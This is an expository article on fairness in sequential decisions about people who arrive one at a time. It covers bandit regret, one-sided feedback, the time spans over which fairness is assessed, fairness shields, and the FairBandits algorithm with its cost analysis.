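# Fairness in sequential decisions about people who arrive one at a time

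## Deciding on people one at a time: the setting and the basic terms

Fairness in sequential decision-making is a subject within machine learning and statistics that concerns decision-makers who judge people one after another while still learning which decisions turn out well. The usual example is a lender. Each applicant needs an answer before the lender has seen later applicants, and the lender finds out whether a person repays only by lending to that person. Employers and colleges are in much the same position. Bechavod and Roth (2022) point out in *Individually Fair Learning with One-Sided Feedback* that an employer sees the work only of the people it hires, and a college sees grades only for the students it admits.

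The sequence of people is a *stream*. Each step is a *round*, in which one person (or, in some models, a small batch) arrives and gets a decision. The total number of rounds, T, is the *horizon*.

### The protocol

Bechavod, Ligett and colleagues (2019), in *Equal Opportunity in Online Classification with Partial Feedback*, write the lender's problem out as a procedure that repeats in every round:

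1. The lender settles on a *policy*, a rule that gives every possible applicant a probability of acceptance.
2. An applicant arrives. The lender sees her features, such as income, credit history and possibly group membership, but not whether she would repay.
3. The lender accepts or refuses her, with the probability that the policy gives.
4. If she gets the loan, the lender learns whether she repays. If she does not, it learns nothing more about her.
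5. The lender adds what it learned to its records and may change the policy before the next applicant comes.

This setting is simpler than real lending because each repayment arrives before the next application, whereas a real loan may take years to default. Grouping applicants into batches makes the model slightly more realistic. *Fairness under uncertainty in sequential decisions* (Lee, Padh and colleagues, 2026) simulates a lender that treats each calendar quarter as a round and updates a single model every quarter using the payments of everyone it has approved.

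In one-shot classification, by contrast, the analyst starts with a fixed dataset in which every past case has a known outcome, fits one rule to it, and applies that rule to new people. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) work in this setting in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. With two groups, a yes-or-no prediction and a yes-or-no outcome, their fairness criteria depend on only eight numbers, which they treat as known because a reasonably large sample estimates them accurately. Correcting an unfair rule is then a linear program whose four unknowns are the probabilities of final acceptance for each combination of group and original prediction.

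### Fairness criteria from the one-shot setting

Write A for the applicant's group (0 or 1), Y = 1 if she would repay, and Ŷ = 1 if the lender accepts her. *Demographic parity* means equal acceptance rates:

Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1)

A lender that approves 70% of one group must approve 70% of the other. *Equal opportunity* applies the same comparison only to people who would repay:

Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = 1) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = 1)

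Creditworthy applicants then have the same chance of a loan whichever group they belong to. *Equalized odds* extends this to people who would default:

Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = y) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = y), for y = 0 and y = 1

So bad risks, too, must slip through at the same rate in both groups.

A lender can satisfy one of these criteria and violate another. Suppose that 60 of 100 applicants in group 0 would repay, and 80 of 100 in group 1. A lender with perfect foresight accepts exactly those 140 people. This satisfies equalized odds but violates demographic parity, since the acceptance rates are 60% and 80%. To bring both rates to 70%, the lender would have to make ten loans in group 0 that will fail and turn away ten people in group 1 who would have repaid. Hardt and colleagues object to demographic parity for this reason, and also because a lender can meet it by picking qualified people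 in one group and unqualified people in the other. A weakness of equal opportunity is that it allows a lender to accept 80% of the repayers in each group but half of the defaulters in one and a tenth in the other, which equalized odds forbids.

Terminology differs slightly in work on streams. Bechavod and colleagues use "equal opportunity" to mean that two groups have equal false positive rates, where the false positive rate is the share of would-be defaulters who get a loan. They also let the two groups' rates differ by up to a tolerance, γ.

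All these criteria constrain averages over groups, and an average promises little to any one person. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, start from pairs of people instead. Their criterion, *individual fairness*, is a Lipschitz condition, which in mathematics means a limit on how fast a function may change:

D(M(x), M(x′)) ≤ d(x, x′), for every pair of people x and x′

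Here M(x) is the set of probabilities that person x faces, D measures how far apart two such sets are, and d measures how different the two people are for the task. For a yes-or-no loan, if D is total variation distance, a common choice, the left side is the gap between two acceptance probabilities. If d puts two applicants 0.05 apart and one has a 60% chance of a loan, the other must have a chance between 55% and 65%. The difficulty is finding d. Dwork and colleagues imagine that a regulator might impose it or a civil rights organisation propose it, and they want it open to public argument.

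When d is small for people who look alike, the condition rules out a sharp cut-off. *Optimal Learning in Fairness-Aware Contextual Bandits* (Xue, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes two loan applicants with almost identical finances who fall on either side of a threshold, so that one is certain to be accepted and the other certain to be refused. Under the paper's version of the condition, the probability of acceptance must rise gradually across a band around the threshold, and decisions inside the band are made by chance. Two similar people therefore face similar probabilities, which is *ex ante* fairness, but they may still get opposite decisions, so the *realised* decisions can look unfair.

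Group criteria are loose in the same way. In an example from Bechavod and colleagues, a lender uses a fair coin to choose between a rule that accepts all women and no men and a rule that accepts all men and no women. Every applicant has a 50% chance of getting a loan, and the error rates for men and women are equal. If the lender tosses the coin once each morning instead of once per applicant, each applicant's chance stays the same, but on any given day all the loans go to one sex.

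### Bandits, exploration and regret

A lender who is still learning wants to make good loans now and gather information for later, but the most informative loan may not be the one that looks best. The standard model of this conflict is the *bandit problem*, named after the slot machine, or one-armed bandit. A decision-maker repeatedly chooses among K options, called *arms*, and sees only the reward of the arm it chose. *Exploration* means choosing an arm partly to learn from the result. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi, 2012) traces the idea to a 1933 paper by William Thompson, who had clinical trials in mind.

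*Regret* measures the price of not knowing in advance. In the simplest version each arm i has a fixed average reward μᵢ, and the best arm has average μ*. Let Δᵢ = μ* − μᵢ be the gap between arm i and the best one, and let Nᵢ be the number of rounds in which the decision-maker chose arm i. Then

Regret = Σᵢ Δᵢ × E[Nᵢ]

or, in words, the gap times the expected number of plays, added up over the arms. (The technical literature calls this quantity pseudo-regret.)

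For example, a hospital might have 1,000 patients and two drugs, one of which cures 70% of patients and the other 50%, so the gap is 0.2. If the hospital splits the patients evenly throughout, 500 of them get the worse drug and the regret is 500 × 0.2 = 100 cures. If it instead tries each drug on 50 patients and gives everyone else whichever did better, the trial loses 50 × 0.2 = 10 cures. The worse drug has about a 2% chance of coming out ahead by luck, which would lose another 900 × 0.2 = 180, so the expected regret is about 13. Too little exploration can also be wasteful. A trial of only five patients per drug loses one cure, but it picks the wrong drug about a quarter of the time, which raises the expected regret to about 53.

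Fixed trial sizes are a crude method, because the right size depends on a gap that nobody knows beforehand. The *upper confidence bound* method, UCB, adjusts as it goes. For rewards between 0 and 1, it gives each arm the score

average reward so far + √(α ln t / (2n))

where t is the current round, n is the number of times the decision-maker has tried that arm, and α is a constant above 2. The decision-maker then picks the arm with the highest score. The second term is the half-width of a confidence interval, a range that contains the true average with high probability, so an arm with few trials gets a large bonus. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi prove that the regret of this method grows only as the logarithm of the number of rounds. Any regret that grows more slowly than the number of rounds is *sublinear*, and the average shortfall per round then shrinks to nothing. Regret of √T, for instance,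 comes to 100 over 10,000 rounds, or 0.01 per round, and to 1,000 over a million rounds, or 0.001 per round.

In a *contextual bandit* the decision-maker sees each person's features before it chooses, so the best arm may differ from one person to the next. This is the version closest to lending. Regret here depends on which policy the algorithm is compared with. Xue and colleagues compare their algorithms with the best policy that satisfies the Lipschitz condition, so their regret leaves out any profit lost to the condition itself, which they calculate separately. Joseph, Kearns and colleagues (2016), in *Fairness in Learning*, compare theirs with the best policy of any kind. They can do so because a lender who knows everyone's quality already meets their criterion, that a worse applicant never has a better chance than a better one. Two algorithms with the same regret can therefore lose quite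 different amounts of profit to fairness.

### What the decision-maker learns, and who arrives next

Under *full feedback* the decision-maker learns the outcome whatever the decision, as if refused applicants later reported whether they would have repaid. Under *bandit feedback* the decision-maker learns only the result of the chosen option, as when a doctor sees how a patient does on one drug but not how she would have done on another. Lending has *one-sided feedback*, which computer scientists also call "apple tasting". Bechavod and Roth stress that this differs from bandit feedback. If an accepted applicant repays, the lender learns both that accepting was right and that refusing would have been a mistake. If the lender refuses, it learns nothing, not even whether the refusal was a mistake. *Monotone Individual Fairness (2024)* points out that, in practice, the lender can therefore score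 every rule it was considering against the outcome after an acceptance, but cannot score even the rule it used after a refusal.

If accuracy is the only goal, one-sided feedback does limited harm. Bechavod and colleagues show that any contextual bandit algorithm can run on one-sided feedback with at most twice its regret bound. Fairness is harder to measure, because the refused applicants' outcomes are *selective labels*, meaning that the lender's own decisions keep them out of the data.

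Models also differ in their assumptions about the order of arrivals. In many of them, each person is an independent draw from one fixed population. A policy then has a fixed false positive rate in that population, which the lender can estimate better as data accumulate. Other models allow any order, including one chosen by an adversary to cause trouble. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi compare this to a rigged casino, where the owner sets the payoffs. Without a fixed population, the lender can only count errors among the people who actually came. The usual goal is to do about as well as the best single rule in hindsight. *On preserving non-discrimination when combining expert advice (2018)* examines whether a learner with this goal stays non-discriminatory when it combines rules that are each non-discriminatory on their own.

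### People as arms and people as rounds

Two different models go by the name "fair bandits", and results from one seldom carry over to the other.

In one setting, the people are the arms. Joseph and colleagues describe a lender who, in each round, picks one of k loan applicants from different populations. Being chosen is the benefit, and fairness concerns who is chosen over whom. Schumann, Lang and colleagues (2019), in *Group Fairness in Bandit Arm Selection*, sort the arms into groups by a protected feature such as age or race. They consider requiring either that every group have the same chance of selection or that each group's chance match its share of the arms. Questions about merit and minimum shares belong to this setting.

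In the other model, each round is a person, and each arm is something that might happen to that person. *Fairness and Welfare Quantification for Regret in Multi-Armed Bandits (2022)* uses the example of a clinical trial, where the t-th patient receives one of k drugs in round t and the reward is that patient's own benefit. *Nash Regret Guarantees for Linear Bandits (2023)* uses the same model, with T people arriving one per round. Fairness here depends on who is worse off because of exploration, whether the benefits are spread evenly, and whether similar people who arrive at different times get similar treatment. How often a drug is chosen has no moral importance.

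In *Fair Exploration via Axiomatic Bargaining*, Baek and Farias (2021) study how groups of patients should share the burden of learning, and they regard fairness between arms as a completely different problem. When the arms are people, the decision-maker wants reward and the people want to be picked. In a clinical trial, doctor and patient want the same thing, so a group's regret is a reasonable measure of what its members lose. The lender in the protocol above fits neither case neatly. Each applicant is a round, and the arms are "accept" and "refuse", but an applicant who would default may still want the loan, so low regret for the lender is not evidence that applicants have done well.

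### Where a stream departs from a fixed dataset

Four features of a stream have no counterpart in one-shot classification. The most obvious is that the decision-maker must act on incomplete information. Bechavod and colleagues require a policy to meet its error-rate constraint on the true population in every round, including the earliest, when the lender knows almost nothing about that population. Accepting everyone, refusing everyone, or running the same lottery for everyone satisfies every criterion above without any data. Any more useful policy depends on estimates, and Lee and colleagues note that these are likely to be weakest for groups that lenders excluded in the past.

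Earlier decisions also shape the data. A lender that stops lending to some kind of applicant no longer learns whether they would repay, and *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels (2026)* shows analytically that naive ways of handling the missing outcomes do not guarantee fairness. Decisions can also change the people themselves. Zhang and Liu (2020), in *Fairness in Learning-Based Sequential Decision Algorithms*, distinguish this from the effect on data and give the example of borrowers who get loans they cannot repay and whose credit scores then fall, which makes their group look riskier to the next lender. Modeling such changes usually requires a Markov decision process rather than a bandit. In a Markov decision process, as Nashed, Svegliato and Blodgett (2023) explain in *Fairness and Sequential Decision Making*, each action also affects the situation that the decision-maker faces next.

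The choices are also irrevocable. An analyst can test a classifier on old data and throw it away, but an algorithm that learns as people arrive makes its mistakes on those people. Expected regret is an average over many hypothetical runs of the same stream. *Nash Social Welfare for Multi Armed Bandits (2026)* objects that patients in a trial live through only one run, so a good average across runs does not help them.

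Finally, people compare their treatment across time. Applicants in a stream face different policies depending on when they arrive, whereas a fixed dataset has no order of arrival. Salem, Gupta and Kamble (2021), in *Algorithmic Challenges in Ensuring Fairness at the Time of Decision*, describe a shop that varies its prices to learn about demand, so that one customer pays much more than an earlier customer for no reason she could discover. Similarly, if a lender relaxes its standards in June because its spring loans went well, an applicant refused in March has been treated worse than an identical applicant in June, even though each policy met the Lipschitz condition while it was in force.

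## Over what span of time a stream of decisions must be fair

The applicant whom the lender refused in March has a good complaint if the lender must treat her as it treats the identical applicant in June, but not if it only has to use a fair policy in each round. Demographic parity and the Lipschitz condition both compare people, but neither determines which duty the lender has. With a fixed dataset, the comparison covers everyone in the data, but with a stream, someone has to decide which rounds it covers and when the lender must meet the condition.

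### Comparing people when only one arrives

The simplest choice is to apply the static criterion separately in each round. Salem and colleagues object that decisions can then change arbitrarily from one round to the next. The shop in their example would meet this criterion as long as it charged everyone the same price on a given day.

A more basic problem is that when each round brings one person, the round contains nobody to compare the applicant with. A lender could accept every man and refuse every woman without ever treating two people in the same round differently. In the protocol of the previous section, any sequence of decisions therefore satisfies a rule that compares only people in the same round, so a fairness requirement has to apply to something other than differences within a round.

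A fairness rule can apply to the whole policy, including the chances the policy would give people who did not apply. Bechavod and colleagues' limit on error rates is an example. A rule can also limit each new decision based on earlier ones, for instance by requiring that an applicant get at least the chance that similar people had before. Or it can apply to running totals, such as the share of each group that a lender has accepted so far.

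Some of these requirements are much easier to check than others. Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness*, model a stream of decisions as a series of coin tosses in which each coin may have a different bias. Fairness can then concern the average result of the tosses so far, the average bias of the coins so far, or the bias of the current coin alone. Anyone with the list of results can calculate their average exactly, whatever process produced them. An outsider cannot see the biases and has to estimate them using assumptions about how they change. A requirement on totals is therefore easy to verify, but it protects an individual applicant much less than a requirement on the policy, which covers her at the moment she applies. The policy requirement is harder to check because her own acceptance or refusal reveals almost nothing about whether the lender met it.

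### The possible spans

Let g(π) be the absolute difference between two groups' chances of acceptance under policy π, and let G(s, t) be the absolute difference between their actual acceptance rates among people who arrived in rounds s to t. The largest difference allowed is κ. To compare decisions with past ones, let xₜ(i) measure how good the decision in round t is for a member of group i, and let c(i, j) be a permitted difference.

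| Span | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Every round | g(πₜ) ≤ κ for every t |
| Against past decisions | xₜ(i) ≥ xₛ(j) − c(i, j) for every s ≤ t |
| Sliding window of k rounds | G(t − k + 1, t) ≤ κ for every t ≥ k |
| Fixed horizon | G(1, T) ≤ κ |
| Periodic | G(1, mT) ≤ κ for m = 1, 2, 3, … |
| Running, after a burn-in of b rounds | G(1, t) ≤ κ for every t ≥ b |
| Limit | G(1, t) → 0 as t grows |

The comparison with past decisions, often called fairness in hindsight, lets a lender become more generous but not less. A stricter version would compare each decision with later ones too. Salem and colleagues use an example about salaries to show why this is usually too strict. If women's average pay in 2022 must be at least men's in 2020, and men's in 2020 at least women's in 2022, then pay can never change. A sliding window is a compromise, and it can apply to single decisions as well as to totals.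 In some research on pricing, a group's price must stay close only to the prices it saw in the last k periods.

Salem and colleagues sort the literature into four families, according to what the constraint depends on:

- *Time-independent* constraints apply the static rule separately in each period.
- *Decision-adaptive* constraints depend on what earlier people received, but not on how those decisions turned out. Fairness in hindsight and the sliding window on prices belong here.
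- *Outcome-adaptive* constraints change as results come in. A lender might have to treat two groups alike until repayment data show, with enough confidence, that they differ.
- Constraints on *statistics over time* concern totals or averages across all arrivals, such as the lowest service rate of any group. They give no guarantee to a person who arrives at a particular moment.

### Fairness that depends on history

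Two schedules can deliver the same totals but differ greatly in how evenly they do so before the end. *Remembering to Be Fair* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which two countries are each to get 40,000 doses of vaccine. One plan sends 20,000 doses a month to country A for two months, then the same to country B. The other sends each country 10,000 a month for four months. Under the first plan, A is ahead by 20,000 doses after one month, 40,000 after two and 20,000 after three, and people in B go unprotected while they wait.

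To describe such cases, Alamdari and colleagues use a function U that turns the history up to round t, hₜ, into a list of how well each party has done, and a function W that turns the list into a score. *Long-term* fairness is W(U(h_T)), the score at the end, and it is the same for both plans. *Periodic* fairness combines the lists from every p-th round into one score. If the score adds up the monthly gaps, it is 80,000 for the plan that serves A first and 0 for the other. *Anytime* fairness is periodic fairness with p = 1. *Bounded* fairness is judged from the history whenever some event occurs, such as the delivery of another million doses. The combined score need not be a sum. If A is ahead one month and B the next, one may want the two gaps to cancel, which requires the score to reflect who was ahead and by how much.

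"Remembering to Be Fair" mainly argues that fairness is often *non-Markovian*, meaning that it depends on the history as well as the present state. Suppose a server has 24 doughnuts for three children, who eat them as soon as they get them. When one doughnut is left, the scene is the same whoever ate the other 23, but the fair choice depends on which child has had only seven.

If the server keeps a count for each child and treats the counts as part of the state, ordinary planning methods apply again. To track demographic parity between two groups, a lender needs only four numbers, the arrivals and acceptances in each group. Alamdari and colleagues prove that a finite memory is enough exactly when U has finitely many possible values and a machine with a fixed number of internal states can compute it. Counts that grow forever don't meet this condition, but that makes no practical difference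 over a limited horizon.

### How soon a gap means anything

Cano Córdoba (2025), in *Towards Responsible AI*, imagines a company hiring a large team. After considering three candidates from each of two groups, it has hired one person from group A and two from group B. The acceptance rates are 1/3 and 2/3, so the gap is 1/3.

Chance alone easily produces such a gap. If the company hires each candidate with probability 1/2 regardless of group, the gap in hiring rates between two groups of n people each has a standard deviation of √(0.5/n). For n = 3 this is about 0.41, and the gap would be at least 1/3 in 69% of cases. For n = 500 it is about 0.03, so a gap of 1/3 would be more than ten standard deviations from zero, and a gap above 0.1 would occur less than 0.2% of the time.

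A tight bound on the actual gap therefore makes little sense in the first few rounds. One answer is to require it only at a fixed horizon. Chen, Günlük and colleagues, in *Online Decision Making with Fairness over Time*, consider a platform that assigns jobs to m workers and wants their average workloads to end up close together. It cannot balance them in every round, because an indivisible job goes to one worker. If yₜ lists the work that round t adds for each worker, and Ψ is the set of acceptable averages, the requirement is

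(y₁ + … + y_T) / T ∈ Ψ

Their algorithm gives each imbalance a penalty that rises as the record drifts from the target, which steers later jobs towards workers who have had less. For m workers and T rounds, the total violation is at most of order √(mT). With four workers and 10,000 rounds, this is 200 units of work, or 0.02 per round, up to a constant factor. The lost reward grows at a similar rate if the rounds come in random order. Chen and colleagues tolerate some violation because full compliance may be impossible. A platform that pursues rewards early on can build up a "fairness debt" that it cannot correct if the later jobs suit only the workers who already have too much.

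A fixed horizon also leaves later decisions unconstrained, so, as Cano Córdoba points out, an algorithm can be fair up to decision T and biased after it. Suppose a regulator checks the company after 1,000 candidates, half from each group, and the company has hired half of each. The company passes, then hires 60% of group A and 40% of group B among the next 1,000. A second check, covering all 2,000 candidates, finds overall rates of 55% and 45%, a gap of 10 percentage points, although the gap among the latest 1,000 was 20 points. A longer record dilutes new bias more, and a gap in it takes longer to repair, because after t decisions one more can change an average by at most about 1/t.

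Limit fairness is even weaker, since a lender could refuse every woman among its first million applicants and still satisfy it. Cano and colleagues show in *Algorithmic Fairness* that no one can verify it without assumptions about the process. Their counterexample is a coin that lands tails every time up to some round k and heads every time after that. An observer who has seen only tails cannot tell whether the long-run proportion of heads will be 0 or 1, because round k may not have happened yet.

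### Enforcing a bound with fairness shields

Regulators usually check fairness after a set time or at regular intervals, such as every quarter or year. *Fairness Shields* (Cano, Henzinger and colleagues, 2024) therefore proposes a program, called a *fairness shield*, that ensures that a system passes these checks. The shield sits between a classifier and the final decision. For each person, it receives only their group, the classifier's recommendation and a penalty for overriding that recommendation, which might be higher when the classifier is more confident. It then accepts or refuses the person so that the gap is at most κ at the horizon in every possible run and the expected total penalty for overrides is as low as possible.

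The calculation works backwards from the horizon. Let v(h) be the lowest expected future cost after history h. At the horizon, v(h) is 0 if the gap is at most κ and infinite if it is larger. At any earlier point,

v(h) = Σₓ θ(x) × min{ v(h, follow), c + v(h, override) }

The sum is over the possible next arrivals x, θ(x) is the probability of each, and c is the cost of overriding. The infinite value makes the bound a hard constraint, because no reduction in cost can justify a decision that could lead to a history from which the shield might fail.

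Suppose the company with six candidates sets κ = 0.3 and, after five candidates, has hired one of three from group A and one of two from group B. If the sixth candidate is from B, hiring her would produce a gap of 1/3, which exceeds κ, so the shield must refuse her even if the classifier recommends her. If the sixth is from A, either decision leaves a gap of at most 0.25. If all four combinations of group and recommendation are equally likely and each override carries a penalty of 1, v is 0.25 before the sixth candidate arrives. The shield uses this value to choose the fifth decision, and the same calculation is repeated back to the first. Since the gap depends on only four counts, the program stores one value for each combination of counts instead of one for each possible history. If the assumed probabilities are wrong, the total penalty may be higher than necessary, but the bound still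 holds.

Cano and colleagues tested this on classifiers they had trained on four public datasets about income, credit, bank marketing and reoffending. The horizon was 100 decisions for demographic parity and 75 for equal opportunity. The classifiers never broke the bound with a shield, but without one they broke it in 44% of cases for demographic parity and 65% for equal opportunity. Some of the unshielded failures are probably due to chance, because with 50 people per group, decisions made by flipping a fair coin break a bound of 0.1 in 27% of runs.

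The loss of accuracy depended heavily on the criterion. At a bound of 0.1, the average loss stayed below 9% for demographic parity. For equal opportunity it ranged from under 2% to about 60%, and was above 50% on the German credit data with groups split by gender. The equal-opportunity shield also requires everyone's true outcome after the decision, but a lender with one-sided feedback never observes the outcomes of people it refused.

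A hard constraint can also have odd effects when one group is rare. Suppose the first 99 of 100 applicants are from group A, and κ = 0.1. If the last applicant is from group B, that group's acceptance rate will be either 0% or 100%. To allow for this possibility, the shield must have kept group A's rate at or below 10%, or at or above 90%. Cano and colleagues expect such lopsided sequences to be rare in most applications. In their bank marketing data, however, the smaller group makes up only 2.6% of people, so 99 random arrivals would all come from the larger group about 7% of the time.

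When fairness is checked periodically, restarting the same shield in each period can leave a large gap in acceptance rates across periods. For example, one person from group A and 49 from group B might arrive in the first 50 rounds, and the system refuses them all. In the next 50 rounds, 49 people from A and one from B arrive, and the system accepts them all. The gap is zero in each period, but over both periods A's acceptance rate is 98% and B's is 2%. A shield that recalculates its plan at the start of each period, using the accumulated counts, can correct for this. In simulations of ten periods of 50 decisions, it met the bound in every run. The restarted shield did so in 96% of runs for demographic parity and in all runs for equal opportunity.

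### Who makes up for earlier imbalance

When a shield corrects the accumulated record, the burden falls on people who arrive late. In another of Cano Córdoba's examples, the bound is 0.2 and the first 1,000 decisions accept 50% of group A and 35% of group B. A shield that recalculates may then let the system accept 50% of A and 72% of B in the next 1,000. The second batch's gap of 0.22 would break the bound on its own, but the combined record is well within it. An applicant from A in the second batch has a worse chance than applicants from B because of decisions about other people, and the people from B whom the system turned away in the first batch gain nothing from the correction. The original imbalance may not have come from bias, since small samples can produce gaps by chance.

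How serious this is depends on the purpose of the requirement. Cano and colleagues introduce their shields with the example of a customer service team in a bilingual country, which needs a balance of speakers of both languages. The requirement is meant to produce a balanced team, so it is reasonable for later hires to correct earlier ones. A loan, by contrast, mainly benefits the person who gets it, so lending to someone else next year does not make up for a wrongful refusal.

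The timing of an application also matters because a shield may leave the classifier alone for a long time and then override it abruptly when the total nears the bound. *Energy Shields for Fairness* (Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner, 2026) criticises earlier shields for this and for guaranteeing nothing in the long run. It proposes a shield that overrides at random, with a probability that rises smoothly as the record moves away from a target. In the paper's simplest model, each decision favours one of two groups, and μ is the share that has gone to one of them. One of the probability curves tested is 4(μ − 0.5)². With this curve, the shield overrides 4% of the decisions that would push μ further from one half when μ is 0.6, and 36% when μ is 0.8.

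If the curve suits the classifier's own rate, μ converges to the target. The long-run share of overrides equals the distance between that rate and the target, so a system that favours one group 65% of the time needs overrides in 15% of rounds to reach one half. The short-run guarantee is looser. For a target of 0.5 and a tolerance of 0.1, the general bound on the probability that μ is outside the range in round t is 2e^(−t/3200). This bound is uninformative until about round 2,200 because it is above 1, but the design procedure calculates the probability exactly for earlier rounds. If the classifier's rate drifts, the shield can keep μ within an interval but cannot make it settle on a target. The interventions are gentler than before, but an applicant's chances still depend on how the system treated earlier applicants.

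## Never favouring a worse candidate over a better one while still learning

An applicant whose chances depend on earlier decisions about other people might object that only her own merit should count. Joseph and colleagues turn this idea into a rule for the model in which the people are the arms and the decision-maker picks one of k candidates, each from a different population, in every round. Each population has its own unknown function that turns a candidate's features into her expected reward, such as the probability that she will repay a loan. Write qᵢ for candidate i's expected reward and pᵢ for the probability that the algorithm picks her, given everything it has seen so far. The algorithm is *δ-fair* if, with probability at least 1 − δ, the following holds in every round and for every pair of candidates i and j:

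pᵢ > pⱼ only if qᵢ > qⱼ

The failure probability δ covers the whole run. If δ is 0.05, there is at least a 95% chance that the algorithm never favours a candidate over someone equally good or better. Two equally good candidates must therefore have equal chances of being chosen. But the rule doesn't require the algorithm to favour the better candidate, so drawing lots among all k candidates in every round satisfies it. It also compares only candidates in the same round, so it imposes no constraint when people arrive one at a time.

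### Equal chances until the evidence is in

A lender who knows everyone's expected reward can obey this rule without losing any reward by picking the best candidate and breaking ties at random, but a lender who is still learning easily breaks it. UCB's bonus for rarely tried arms sometimes makes it pick a worse candidate with certainty. Picking whoever has the best record so far also breaks the rule when a worse candidate is ahead by luck. In *Fair Algorithms for Infinite and Contextual Bandits*, Joseph, Kearns and colleagues (2016) count the people whom UCB passes over for a less qualified candidate in the same round. Such rounds become a shrinking share of the total, but they can still affect many people.

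To be δ-fair, a learner has to keep two candidates' chances equal until the data show which one is better. Joseph and colleagues designed an algorithm called FairBandits that does this when each arm has a fixed average reward. A loan officer would be in this position after sorting applicants into k classes whose members look identical. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Every arm has a confidence interval, which starts as [0, 1]. After n trials of the arm, it runs from B below the arm's average reward to B above it, where B = √(ln(π²(t + 1)²/(3δ)) / (2n)), t is the round and π is the number 3.14.
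2. Two arms are *linked* if their intervals overlap, and *chained* if a series of links connects them.
3. In each round, FairBandits finds the arm whose interval reaches highest and keeps every arm chained to it. It removes all other arms permanently.
4. It picks one of the remaining arms at random, with equal probabilities, and updates that arm's interval.

Suppose the intervals are [0.2, 0.5] for arm A, [0.4, 0.7] for B and [0.6, 0.9] for C. A is clearly worse than C. But A and B might both have a true average of 0.45, so they must have equal chances of being picked. B and C might both have a true average of 0.65, so they must also have equal chances. Each arm is then picked with probability 1/3. If the algorithm picked C more often than A, it would have to treat B differently from at least one of them without good evidence.

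Now suppose that B's interval narrows to [0.52, 0.58]. It no longer overlaps A's or C's, so the chain breaks. C's interval is the highest, so FairBandits drops A and B and picks C from then on. If B's interval had narrowed only to [0.52, 0.65], FairBandits would have dropped only A and picked B or C with a chance of 1/2 each.

In a real run, playing the arms equally narrows all three intervals at about the same pace. With δ = 0.05, the formula gives intervals of the original width after about 410 trials per arm. If the averages stay at 0.35, 0.55 and 0.75, the chain breaks when the half-width falls below 0.1, which takes about 1,010 trials per arm, or about 3,000 rounds. Until then, A gets a third of the loans.

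FairBandits is δ-fair because, with probability at least 1 − δ, every interval contains its arm's true average in every round. In that case, any arm the algorithm removes is worse than every arm it keeps, and the arms it keeps all have the same chance of being chosen.

### Why the cost grows with the cube of the number of candidates

After t rounds, each remaining arm has had about t/k trials, so its interval is about √(k/t) wide, leaving out logarithms. A chain of k arms can stretch across k such widths. The worst arm in the chain may therefore be about k√(k/t), or √(k³/t), below the best. Adding this up over T rounds gives the regret bound that Joseph and colleagues prove for δ below 1/√T:

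Regret = O(√(k³ T ln(Tk/δ)))

The average loss per round is then about √(k³/T). Since rewards lie between 0 and 1, no algorithm can lose more than 1 per round, so the bound is uninformative until T exceeds about k³. Without the fairness rule, T only has to exceed about k. For ten arms, that is roughly 1,000 rounds with the rule and 10 without it, ignoring constants and logarithms.

A better algorithm would not help much, because Joseph and colleagues also prove that every δ-fair algorithm can incur a constant loss per round for at least order k³ ln(1/δ) rounds. In their proof, arm i's average is either 1/3 + i/(3k) or 1/3 + (i + 1)/(3k), with equal probability, so each arm has a one-in-four chance of equalling the next one up. With ten arms, the two possible averages are 1/30 apart. Until the data make it very unlikely that two neighbouring arms are equal, a fair algorithm must give them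 the same chance of being chosen. This applies to every pair of neighbours, so all k arms must have the same chance.

Telling two neighbouring rungs apart takes about k² ln(1/δ) trials of an arm. Under equal play, each arm gets one trial every k rounds on average, so the lottery lasts about k³ ln(1/δ) rounds. With ten arms, the lottery earns about 0.53 per round, while the best arm would earn at least 0.67. The same lower bound holds for a weaker rule that requires only equal chances for equally good candidates, so the long lottery comes from having to treat equals equally before anyone knows which candidates are equal.

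The people making the decisions may not want to accept this loss. Kannan, Kearns and colleagues (2017), in *Fairness Incentives for Myopic Agents*, consider platforms such as Airbnb, where hosts choose their own guests and may care only about the next booking. The platform can pay a host to accept a guest the host would not otherwise have chosen. If it sees everything the hosts see, total payments of order √(k³T) can make every round fair. An outside regulator might see only whom the hosts chose, not how the stays went. With three or more arms, its payments must then grow in proportion to T, because the first round without a full payment has a constant probability of being unfair. If the regulator tolerates about k² unfair rounds, total payments fall back to order √(k³T).

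### Candidates with features

When candidates differ in their features, the learner must learn a function of those features for each population instead of one average. Joseph and colleagues show that the difficulty of learning these functions fairly depends on how hard they are to learn in an older model of prediction, *Knows What It Knows* (KWIK). A KWIK learner receives examples one at a time and must either give a prediction within ε of the truth or output "I don't know". If it outputs "I don't know", it then receives a result for that example. Its *KWIK bound*, m, is the largest number of times it can output "I don't know".

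A lender can turn KWIK learners into a fair algorithm by running one for each population. If any learner outputs "I don't know" about a candidate, the lender draws lots among all k candidates. Otherwise, it puts an interval of ±ε around each prediction and draws lots among the candidates chained to the top one. The lender can lose a full unit of reward in a round with an "I don't know", and the learner that gave that output receives its candidate's result only if the lottery picks that candidate, which happens one time in k. Each learner may therefore cause about k × m such rounds, and all k learners together about k² × m.

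The conversion also works in reverse, turning a fair algorithm into a KWIK learner. To predict an applicant's probability of repaying, the learner compares her with an imaginary rival whose expected reward is known, and raises that reward from 0 to 1 in small steps to see whom the fair algorithm favours. If the algorithm favours her over a rival at 0.6 but favours a rival at 0.7 over her, her value must lie between 0.6 and 0.7. If it gives her and the rival equal chances at two or more levels, the learner outputs "I don't know". At least one of those rivals differs from her in value, so giving them equal chances loses reward, and an algorithm with low regret cannot do this often. A class of functions is therefore easy to learn fairly if and only if its KWIK bound is small.

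When expected reward is a weighted sum of d features, the KWIK bound is moderate, of order d³/ε⁴. A learner that has seen enough varied candidates to estimate the d weights accurately can also predict the reward of candidates unlike any it has seen. For large T, this gives a fair algorithm with regret of order T^(4/5) k^(6/5) d^(3/5), up to logarithmic factors, which is sublinear in T.

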